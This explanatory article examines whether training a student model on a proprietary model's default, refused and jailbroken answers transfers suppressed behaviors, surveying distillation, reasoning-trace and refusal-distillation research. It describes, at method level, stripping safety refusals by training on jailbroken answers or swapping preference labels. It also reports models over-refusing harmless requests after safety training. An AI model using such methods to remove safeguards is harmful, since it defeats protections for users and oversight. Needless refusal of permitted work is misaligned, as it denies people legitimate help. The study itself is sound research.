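# Can Paired Outputs from a Jailbroken Proprietary Model Transfer Its Suppressed Behaviors to Another Model?

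## What would it mean to transfer a suppressed behavior?

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send a prompt to the company's servers and receive an answer. Some customers then train their own models on the answers. This practice has ordinary uses, but in 2026 it became the subject of a diplomatic dispute, in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

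A *suppressed behavior* is something a model can do but does not do by default, because its developer has trained it not to or has added a filter that blocks it. The familiar cases involve dangerous requests, but the definition also covers harmless ones. Suppose a vendor trains a model never to give an opinion on films. The model's training text included thousands of reviews, and it could rank Hitchcock's thrillers if the vendor allowed it. A user who asks for the ranking gets a polite refusal and an offer to summarize the plots. Now suppose someone gets the model to give its opinions anyway, and another company trains a second model on them. Does the second model learn to judge films, and in what sense?

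### How a vendor trains a refusal

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In pre-training, the developer trains a neural network on an immense amount of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model has learned grammar and facts and will continue almost any text, but it has no fixed policy about which questions to answer.

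Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. If the scores are based on people's ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

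A *refusal* is an answer that declines a request, and developers can train a model to refuse at both of these steps. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. For the supervised step, OpenAI attached the relevant written policy to each safety-related prompt, had a reasoning model answer using the policy, and used another model to filter out unsafe answers. It then removed the policy from the prompts and trained on the remaining prompts and answers, so that the finished model answers as if the policy were still in the prompt. For the film model, the policy might be a page on staying neutral about films, and the training set would pair film questions with neutral answers.

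For the reinforcement step, Yuan and colleagues multiplied two scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it follows the policy. A witty ranking of Hitchcock's thrillers might have an *h* of 0.9, but it breaks the film policy, so *s* is 0 and the reward is 0. A refusal that points the user to published reviews might have an *h* of 0.5 and an *s* of 1, for a reward of 0.5. A curt "no" also follows the policy, but it gets almost no reward because it is unhelpful. Training therefore pushes the model toward declining politely and offering something else.

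OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse. GPT-5 can also give a general answer that leaves out the operational detail. In a controlled comparison where only the safety training differed, GPT-5's method produced safer answers than the older one to prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe answers to openly malicious prompts. A recent model's default answer may therefore be partial and differ from an unrestricted answer mainly in how much detail it contains, which is a subtler difference for another model to learn than the one between complying and refusing.

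Outsiders can at least read what the default behavior is supposed to be. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduces the latest version of what the company calls "our public description of how we want our models to behave".

Only a refusal that comes from safety training suppresses a behavior that could be transferred. A model may also refuse because it lacks the knowledge to answer. If the film model's training text never mentioned a certain Hungarian silent film, for example, the model should say it does not know the plot. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of refusal. In one of its experiments, the researchers trained both kinds into versions of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, one after the other. The models kept their general ability and factual accuracy if they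 learned the knowledge refusals first, but lost a good deal of both if they learned the safety refusals first. An outsider cannot always tell from the wording alone which kind of refusal a model has given.

A model that will not do something usually still has the ability to do it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, draw on earlier research to argue that post-training discourages a model from using an unwanted capability on common inputs but leaves the capability intact. The film model still has the reviews in its weights, in whatever form pre-training left them.

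A filter, by contrast, is separate software that scans prompts or answers and blocks the ones that break a rule, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The vendor of the film model could skip the training and install a filter that cuts off any answer containing a star rating. Buyers can sometimes tell which mechanism stopped them. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*, the API attaches a special stop code when a filter interrupts an answer, whereas a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. The difference matters for copying because a second model can learn to imitate a written refusal but not a filter, which stays on the vendor's servers.

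### What the buyer of an answer can see

Customers of a proprietary model receive the text of its answers but not its weights. Recent models also write long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and vendors withhold most of it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* documentation states that the company does not expose the raw reasoning, though customers can request a summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* page, no API setting returns the raw reasoning, and a different model writes the summaries that customers can request. On the newer Claude models, summaries are also off by default.

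Token probabilities are mostly unavailable too. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but the visible text shows only the token that was chosen. Just before the film model declines to rank Hitchcock, for example, it might give a probability of a few percent to a word that would have begun a real opinion, and a buyer with the probabilities could see that. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a participant quotes the API's error message: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of these probabilities). But in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread there, a developer reports reliably getting the probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off and the answer in free-form text.

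### Training one model on another's answers

*Distillation*, or imitation, means training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 used a large model to label synthetic data and trained a smaller model on the labels. In 2015 Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match the probability the teacher gives to each possible answer. Such methods need access to the teacher's probabilities or internal states, and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) groups them as "white-box" distillation. When the teacher is available only through an API, the student must learn by "black-box" distillation, which uses only the teacher's text.

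The standard black-box method is plain supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers; *SODA* (2026) describes it as the field's default baseline. The trainer sends prompts *q* to the teacher, stores the answers *r*, and adjusts the student to make this quantity, written out in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log P_{S}\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

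Given prompt number *i* and the teacher's answer up to token *t*, the student assigns a probability to the token the teacher actually wrote, and the formula adds a penalty that grows as that probability falls. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The formula applies the same rule to every token, whether it belongs to the opinion that *Vertigo* drags, the "Great question!" in front of it or the apology in a refusal, and doesn't mark any of them as the part worth learning.

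Developers routinely distill their own large models into small ones, and many open licenses permit outsiders to do the same. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) distinguishes such authorized distillation from "adversarial" distillation, which is often covert and in breach of the vendor's terms. The brief warns that outsiders can copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. It presents no experimental evidence for this, and the Forum is an industry body whose members, including the big vendors, have a commercial interest in the matter. Still, the warning seems plausible because a student model is trained only on the answers that somebody chose to collect.

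Those answers need not be the default ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and a *jailbroken answer* is the resulting output. Jailbreaks have become harder to find but remain common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an initiative that crowdsourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A jailbreak changes the prompt but not the weights, so a jailbroken opinion on *Vertigo* comes from the same film model that otherwise declines to give one. The opinion is evidence that the model already had the ability, though it may be worse than the one the model would have given if the vendor had never restricted it.

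### Three things the student might gain

"Transferring a suppressed behavior" can mean that the student starts complying with requests it used to refuse. For example, a student that declined to judge films before training judges them afterwards. This change does not require any new knowledge.

Transfer can also mean that the student gains the *withheld knowledge or skill*. If the teacher is a shrewd judge of editing and pacing, for example, the student may come to judge films better than it could before. This is much harder to achieve. A willing student with no grasp of editing will give confident but worthless answers, and a simple count of compliant answers may not reveal the problem. The usual safety score, the *unsafe response rate*, has the same weakness. It is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully, and it can rise as soon as a student becomes willing, even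 if its answers would be little use to anyone.

The student might instead pick up the teacher's *manner and self-description* without becoming a better critic. For example, it might adopt the teacher's dislike of musicals, its habit of opening with a compliment, or the name of the teacher's vendor when a user asks the student what it is.

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on the second meaning, using Korean as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then distilled the English-only model into two students, a copy of the bilingual model and a network with random weights, until both behaved almost exactly like their teacher. When they fine-tuned both students on Korean, the bilingual copy relearned it quickly, while the other student learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher did.

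In a second round, the teacher was a bilingual model whose Korean had been suppressed by standard methods. Students that started from random weights learned its English but mostly did not learn its suppressed Korean, even though they trained on the teacher's full output probabilities, which carry more information than the text an API buyer receives. The models were tiny by current standards, at 100 million weights, but the result suggests that training on a teacher's default answers is a poor way to transfer a skill those answers don't show. Transferring the skill probably requires getting it into the text first.

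### Four kinds of training data

The experiments on this subject differ above all in what they put into the student's training set.

| Training data | In the film example |
|---|---|
| Harmless answers only | Plot summaries, cast lists, recipes; no request for an opinion appears |
| Answers that include refusals | The same material, plus requests for opinions and the teacher's polite refusals |
| Jailbroken answers alone | Requests for opinions, each with the opinion the teacher gave after a jailbreak |
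| Pairs of default and jailbroken answers | Each request for an opinion with both the refusal and the opinion |

A training set that includes refusals can transfer the suppression itself, so the student may learn to decline film questions because its teacher did. Training on jailbroken answers alone instead makes the student more willing to give judgments, and it also transfers some of the teacher's own judgments.

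A *preference pair* consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" by the trainer and the other "rejected". A method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on a pair of film answers is ordinary safety training if the refusal is marked as chosen, but swapping the labels trains the refusal away. Because both answers come from the same teacher and prompt, a pair isolates the difference between them more cleanly than a single answer could. But the refusal may be two lines long and the opinion five paragraphs, and a student could learn from such pairs that longer answers are better.

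Even harmless answers, which seem the least consequential of the four, can change a student's refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that refusal weakened in all 21 lightweight fine-tunes on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, across seven chat models.

To interpret a result like that one, we need to distinguish inherited behaviors from released ones. A behavior is *inherited* if it came from the teacher's data, and *released* if the student already had it and training only removed whatever was suppressing it. A student that starts reviewing films after training on plot summaries and recipes is most likely expressing opinions it already had. If it starts calling *Vertigo* overlong, in its teacher's words, it has probably inherited at least part of that behavior.

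## Does a student copy its teacher's style or its capability?

In the spring of 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies came close to the original. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) checked such claims by training their own copies. The copies did very well when people were asked which answers they preferred, but badly on standard tests with known correct answers.

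### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

The students were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and LLaMA with 7 or 13 billion. The researchers did not need the API for general training data, because users had already posted so many of ChatGPT's answers online. They gathered about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers, and trained the students on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens.

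About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 new prompts. Each worker saw one answer from ChatGPT and one from a student, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. They judged roughly 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4, also used as a judge, rated the students somewhat less favorably but showed the same trends.

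The standard tests covered academic subjects, programming, school mathematics and factual questions. Students trained on the general data scored no higher on them than the same models did before training, and sometimes lower. Training on more ChatGPT answers didn't raise their scores.

One of the paper's examples shows how both results could be true. ChatGPT and the student both explain how one type of learning algorithm improves on another. Both open with an overview paragraph, then list differences and close with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the student's is wrong throughout, but a reader would need to know the subject to notice.

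Gudibande and colleagues also measured the resemblance directly. The last column of the table below compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on how closely any imitator could resemble ChatGPT.

| Measure of style | LLaMA before training | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list where ChatGPT gave one | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph where ChatGPT gave one | 2% | 48% | 55% |
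| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The student learned some of ChatGPT's style from very little data. After training on 20 million tokens, it sounded authoritative 99% of the time, but it gave a list in only half of the cases where ChatGPT did.

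### How much of the gap does a student close?

A student's score after training is hard to interpret alone, since it depends on how good the student was to begin with and how good its teacher is. *Gap recovered* takes both into account. It is the student's gain divided by the original distance between student and teacher on the same test:

$$G = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{t - s_{\text{before}}}$$

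Here *s* is the student's score and *t* is the teacher's. A value of 0% means that training did not change the student's score, 100% means that the student matched the teacher's score, and a negative value means that the student got worse.

Gudibande and colleagues evaluated students on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge about topics with Wikipedia articles. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before imitation training and ChatGPT scored 31, a gap of 11 points. One student trained on the general conversations and fell to 15, so the share of the gap it closed was (15 − 20) / 11, or −45%. Another trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples that resembled the test's own questions and rose to 27, closing (27 − 20) / 11, or 64%, of the gap.

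The researchers did the same for summarizing news articles, with a targeted set of ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 online posts. The percentages here follow from their scores:

| Student and test | Before | General data | Targeted data | ChatGPT | Gap recovered, general | Gap recovered, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, factual questions | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 | −50% | 36% |
| 13B, factual questions | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 | −45% | 64% |
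| 7B, summarizing | 22.1 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 39.9 | 37% | 40% |
| 13B, summarizing | 27.3 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 39.9 | 27% | 50% |

General data did help with summarizing, and for the smaller student it helped almost as much as targeted data. Unlike with factual questions, a student can probably gain a good deal just by learning what the output should look like, because the summarizing score counts the words a summary shares with a reference text.

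The formula also applies to style. On the list measure in the earlier table, training on general data recovered 97% of the gap ((81 − 13) / (83 − 13)), but the same kind of data made factual answers worse.

Gap recovered can be misleading when student and teacher start close together, because a small change in score then produces a large percentage. In the 13B factual case, each point on the test is 9% of the gap. The measure also doesn't identify the source of a gain.

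### Why the narrow data worked

It seems odd that 6,000 examples could do what tens of thousands of conversations could not. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training, which uses roughly 1,000 times more text than their imitation data, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. Six thousand short answers can't contain much of Wikipedia, but they can teach a student to answer this sort of question briefly and specifically, using what it already knows.

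If so, much of the 64% comes from capability that the student already had and the training brought out. Some may still come from the teacher, because ChatGPT wrote the examples to resemble the test and may have included facts that the test covers. The scores alone don't show how much came from each source.

The general data instead trained the students to be conversational, which doesn't help on a test that requires a name or a date, and the researchers attribute part of the decline to this mismatch. They also warn that training on answers beyond a student's knowledge may teach it to make things up. Suppose a teacher reviews an obscure Hungarian silent film and names its director, and the student has never come across the film. The student has no knowledge of the director to recall, but it can learn from the example that a review should contain a confident-sounding name.

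Using a larger LLaMA improved the test scores far more than adding imitation data did. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was that the open models were weak, and that a group with a base model as good as the vendor's could copy the vendor's style and behavior quite easily. They had tried only supervised fine-tuning and fairly simple ways of collecting data, and acknowledged that other methods might do better.

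### Reasoning traces raised real scores

Later imitation efforts used *reasoning traces*, the working that a model writes before its final answer, including abandoned attempts and corrected mistakes. Models such as OpenAI's o1, from 2024, learned to write long traces through reinforcement learning, and students trained on long worked solutions did get better at hard problems.

In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected tens of thousands of long solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems through o1's API. Their student was Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open model already specialized in mathematics. They first trained it to write detailed step-by-step solutions, then trained it on the collected ones. It solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school contest, while o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini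 solved 21. A one-problem lead is too small to rank the student above o1-preview, but the student also scored slightly higher on a set of 500 problems, with 87.2% against o1-preview's 85.5%, while o1-mini scored 90%.

DeepSeek did this on a much larger scale. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) recounts that in January 2025 the company used its reasoning model R1 to write around 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and used them to train open Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters by plain supervised fine-tuning. R1 itself performed about as well as o1 in mathematics, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the 32B and 70B students beat o1-mini at mathematics and coding tasks. It also reports DeepSeek's finding that small models did better after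 distillation than after the same reinforcement learning that had produced R1's abilities.

Most of this fits what Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023, though it looks like a reversal. The students of 2024 and 2025 started out as far better models than LLaMA, and they had more data. Even if R1's solutions averaged only 1,000 tokens, they would total 800 million tokens, more than five times the largest ChatGPT set. The imitation was also targeted, since the students were both trained and tested on mathematics.

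The traces also matter because a bare answer of "204" gives a student almost no information about how to solve a problem. A trace might show an attempt to factor an expression, the discovery that factoring doesn't help, and a switch to another approach. The student is trained to predict each of those steps.

The gains did not extend to every ability. In a second experiment, Huang, Zou and colleagues trained Qwen's general-purpose 72B model on 10,750 examples in English and Chinese, drawn from the same mathematical solutions. Ratings of its answers to open-ended questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one set and from 77.2 to 87.2 on another, and the model became slightly less likely to go along with a user's errors. But once again, a student's answers came to look better without its factual knowledge improving. Its accuracy on three tests of that knowledge fell from 10.58% to 10.41%, from 47.08%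 to 45.76%, and from 69.08% to 62.65%.

### How much of the reasoning gain is form?

In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) studied what a student learns from a trace. They first analyzed 17,000 successful traces and found a common structure. The traces restate the problem, explore approaches, check results and combine the findings, often doubling back. Phrases such as "Wait", "Let me check" or "What if" mark the changes of direction. They sorted these markers into four types, and 96.1% of the successful traces contained at least three of them.

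They then built two training sets of about 18,000 examples each. One contained real traces from R1. The other contained solutions by GPT-4o, which had no specialized training in long reasoning but followed the same structure and used the same kinds of phrases. Both sets included only solutions with correct answers. The researchers trained three students on them: Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 32B.

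Students trained on GPT-4o's imitation traces performed nearly as well as those trained on real traces, and in some cases equally well. Ministral more than tripled its AIME score with either kind of trace. Students improved substantially even when trained on imitation traces that the researchers had altered to lead to wrong answers.

The experiment leaves open whether the students learned more than style. GPT-4o is good at mathematics, so its solutions had substance as well as style, and even a solution with a wrong answer may contain many sound steps before the error. Style can also affect whether reasoning reaches the right answer. Stopping to check a calculation can catch a mistake, whereas adding a list to a film review doesn't make it more accurate. The students wrote much longer solutions after training, and longer reasoning was correlated with success.

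*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares solutions to AIME problems from a distilled model and from DAPO-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning without distillation. Words like "wait" and "maybe" appeared often in the distilled model's solutions and almost never in DAPO-32B's. The distilled model also seemed to explore alternatives more actively and change direction more often.

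Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning tend to write more on problems that take people longer. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measures this tendency by correlating the length of a model's reasoning with human reaction times. The correlation was 0.64 for the teachers, but across the 14 models tested, distillation largely failed to pass the tendency on. Students copied the length of their teachers' reasoning without learning when to reason at length. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, also observe that long traces encourage students to be wordy.

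### When another model's answers make a student worse

The first half of that Chinese title refers to an old story about a man who went to the city of Handan to learn its people's elegant walk. He never mastered it and forgot his own walk while trying. A student model can similarly fail to learn its teacher's abilities and lose some of its own.

*The Quality-Utility Paradox*, a study presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, compares training small models on math solutions written by a stronger model with training them on their own solutions. It reports that the stronger model's polished solutions often got higher quality scores, but training on them could leave a small model performing worse than training on its own. Its explanation is that the stronger model may write in a style that is hard for the smaller one to learn, even where the logic is better.

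In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues, a different group from the one that distilled o1, found the same problem in students that could already reason well. Training such a student only on a teacher's solutions lowered its score on LCB-Pro, a coding benchmark, by 3.25%. The researchers then had the teacher and student take turns writing each solution. The teacher supplied the core reasoning, and the combined text stayed closer to the student's style. Training on these solutions raised the score by 11.25%. The researchers conclude that the gap in style between the training data and the student is the key factor.

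A plausible reason is that a reasoning model's skill is tied to the style in which it learned to reason. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for solving problems with its own notation and its own routine for checking. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's text pushes it into a style that it hasn't practiced in this way. If that is right, the student still has the ability but has lost access to it, and a little further training in its own style should restore much of its performance.

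This also helps reconcile the losses with DeepSeek's success. The Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek used had not been through long reasoning training, so they had few reasoning habits to lose. Open models in 2026 often have been through such training. For them, a negative gap recovered may mean only that the teacher's style disrupted those habits. It doesn't prove that the teacher had nothing useful to teach.

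### Full traces against summaries

In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), OpenAI describes the reasoning it withholds from customers as the model's "internal record for working through a task" and warns that this reasoning could help others reproduce the model's capabilities. The company tested that idea in an experiment published in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on November 20, 2026.

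The design and results appear in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. A teacher of the same class as GPT-6 Astra worked through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two students from the same starting model. One learned from the summaries that customers can see, and the other from the full traces. Both then received a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The two tests were ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws, and SEC-bench Pro, another test of cybersecurity skill. These are the scores when the students could reason at greatest length, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count:

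| Test and stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on full traces worked better than training on summaries in all four comparisons. OpenAI concluded that protecting its models' reasoning limits the transfer of capability, even when each recorded task is harmless, because a student can use the skill on other tasks. But a full trace is also much longer than a summary, so the student trained on full traces may have done better only because it had more text to learn from. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in its conclusion. It plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training procedures.

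The summaries were still useful. On SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on them went from 1.5% to 30.6% with a light round of reinforcement learning, which needs no further access to the teacher. That 29.1-point gain is much larger than the final 7.8-point gap between the two students.

The student trained on summaries also reasoned more efficiently. When OpenAI limited both students to about 16,000 tokens after reinforcement learning, that student scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the other scored 13.6%. A student that has learned to reason at great length may run out of tokens before it makes progress, which would fit the finding that students copy the length of their teacher's reasoning without learning when that length is useful.

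### What this predicts for refusals

A refusal involves both a style (an apology, a reason and an offer to help with something else) and a decision about which requests to decline. The evidence on imitation suggests that the style and the decision will transfer differently.

The style of refusals should transfer easily because they are short and repetitive. A student that can learn when to use lists from general conversations should also be able to learn to write "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Gudibande and colleagues found that their students also became less toxic as they were trained on more ChatGPT data.

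The decision to refuse is harder to predict, because it depends on what the student already knows. Most chat models have some idea of what a dangerous request looks like, and a few examples may be enough to connect that knowledge to a refusal. A student is less likely to already know an idiosyncratic rule. If the film model's vendor forbids opinions on films but allows them on television series, a student that sees a handful of refusals might refuse all questions about film and television, or copy the apology and then rank Hitchcock's thrillers anyway. It would probably need targeted examples of both forbidden and allowed requests to learn the boundary.

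The same reasoning suggests that a student trained on jailbroken answers will pick up the teacher's willingness to answer sooner than its skill. Judging a film well takes knowledge or a way of thinking. Students gained little knowledge from imitation in the 2023 experiments, and they learned ways of thinking better from full traces than from the summaries that customers get. The unsafe response rate would not show this difference between willingness and skill, but gap recovered on a test of the skill would.

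Imitation alone gives little reason to expect the style or the decision to transfer when the data contain neither. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) tested this in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that was 45 points more censored on politically sensitive questions about China than on matched control questions. They trained American open models on its answers to finance problems. The students got better at financial reasoning but were no more censored than before. The study comes from CTGT, which had reason to want this result because it sells AI to financial firms and has released one of the resulting models.

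Yu and colleagues also trained a student on its own answers, and it reached the same finance score as a student taught by the stronger Chinese model. The teacher may therefore have contributed little to the gain.

A student's safety behavior can change even when its training data contains no unsafe answers to copy. Huang, Zou and colleagues trained their general-purpose student only on mathematical solutions. Its score on one set of safety questions fell from 92% to 86.5%, while its score on a second set rose slightly and its score on a third stayed at 100%.

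## Do refusals carry over when they are in the training data?

A student model is most likely to inherit its teacher's refusals when its training data includes them. In experiments with such data, models with no earlier safety training became safer, but several models that already refused well became less safe.

### Students with no safety training to lose

Gudibande and colleagues measured their students' drop in toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a model to write insults or abuse. Perspective, an automatic scoring service, rated the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's continuations. The researchers concluded that students inherit the teacher's "safety and toxicity style", including its tendency to decline questionable requests.

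This LLaMA was a base model, so it had no trained refusals to lose. The test also measures refusal only indirectly. Polite, encyclopedic prose counts as non-toxic, so the student could have improved just by learning ChatGPT's tone.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe answers, mostly refusals, to 2,000 provocative questions. They then mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these into 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained base models from the LLaMA and Falcon families on the result. A few hundred safe answers, about 3% of the data, made the models much safer and had little effect on their standard test scores. Models trained on too many safe answers began to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds, because they had learned to decide when to refuse partly from vocabulary.

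### Refusals from o1-mini

Chat models often refuse less reliably in languages such as Swahili than in English. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to fix this with refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. They sent it about 28,000 safety-related prompts in ten languages from the XSafety collection and fine-tuned three chat models on its answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on MultiJail, which has 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, including six languages absent from the training data. GPT-4o classed each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant).

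The table gives the unsafe response rates. The last column comes from a follow-up experiment that used only o1-mini's simplest refusals.

| Student | Before training | After all answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher's rate was 3.1%, so all three students learned from a safer model. When the researchers repeated the full training, Gemma averaged 19.7% and Qwen 8.6%, which confirms that both got worse. Llama's change was within the noise, and three of its four runs ended slightly below 12.5%. But in those three runs, Llama's share of safe answers fell from 77% to about 71% because more of its answers were invalid.

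Larger students did no better. The unsafe response rate rose from 3.2% to 11.6% for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 4.8% to 11.6% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and from 6.9% to 7.7% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to o1-mini's answers. A grader model classed 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which are technically safe but discuss the sensitive subject at some length. For example, the film model might decline to rank Hitchcock's thrillers and then spend three paragraphs on why critics admire *Vertigo*. A student trained on such answers could learn to discuss the merits of films without learning where the teacher would stop.

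They also suggest that distillation magnified the teacher's occasional lapses, though they did not test this separately. Their third explanation is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a narrow task erases what a model learned earlier. The students' scores in school mathematics did fall, from 70% to 63% for Llama, 61% to 53% for Gemma and 92% to 87% for Qwen.

The follow-up experiment supports the first explanation. After training on only simple refusals, Llama closed 70% of the gap to its teacher's unsafe response rate and Qwen closed 64%. Gemma still ended up more than twice as unsafe as it began, though it was safer than after training on the full data. Mathematics scores stayed low for all three, so whatever weakened their mathematics did not necessarily make them unsafe.

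But the follow-up also dropped the 10% of answers that fit neither class, which would include any in which o1-mini complied, and it made the training set 43% smaller. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the students had begun to refuse harmless requests, which training on refusals can cause. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested DirectRefusal, which trains a model to refuse immediately without reasoning about the request. Qwen3-8B gave fewer harmful answers afterwards, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 37.6%.

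### Why refusals helped some students and harmed others

The student's starting point probably explains much of the difference. A base model has no trained refusals, so almost any examples will help. A chat model already has refusals that its developer trained with some care, and further fine-tuning can damage them. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that even distillation on harmless tasks can damage refusals.

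In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models on SafeChain, a public set of safe answers and reasoning traces from a larger DeepSeek model. Four of the models became safer. They gave harmful answers to between 49% and 73% of harmful prompts before training, and to between 34% and 51% afterwards. The fifth, Qwen3-8B, was the safest to begin with, and its rate rose from 27% to 34%.

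The o1-mini results show a similar pattern. Of the six students, the three that started with the lowest unsafe response rates had the largest increases. But six models are too few to be conclusive, and two of those three were Gemmas. Zhang and colleagues suspect that differences between model families caused this pattern.

The share of refusals differed too. Bianchi and colleagues mixed their refusals with ordinary instructions, whereas every prompt from XSafety concerned safety, so the students were not trained on other tasks. This difference seems to explain the loss of mathematical skill better than the loss of safety, because the students trained only on simple refusals had an even higher share of refusals in their data, and two of them became safer.

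Clearer answers can also help a student that already has safety training. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used the same prompt collection and test as Zhang and colleagues, and two of the same students. But they had GPT-4o write the answers, and told it to refuse unsafe questions politely and explain why. They report that the failure rate fell from 21.2% to 8.5% for Llama and from 21.7% to 17.1% for Qwen. This rate counts invalid answers as well as unsafe ones, so it is not comparable with the figures in the table above.

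This improvement came with a drop in Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge test, from 48.2% to 17.7%. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The lower score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

### Refusals in the student's own words

Another possible cause is that the teacher's wording differs from the student's. A student trained on another model's refusals has to change its style as well as when it refuses, and changing its style can disrupt other abilities, as it did for students that learned to reason from another model's solutions. If this is the cause, refusals that the student wrote itself should work better.

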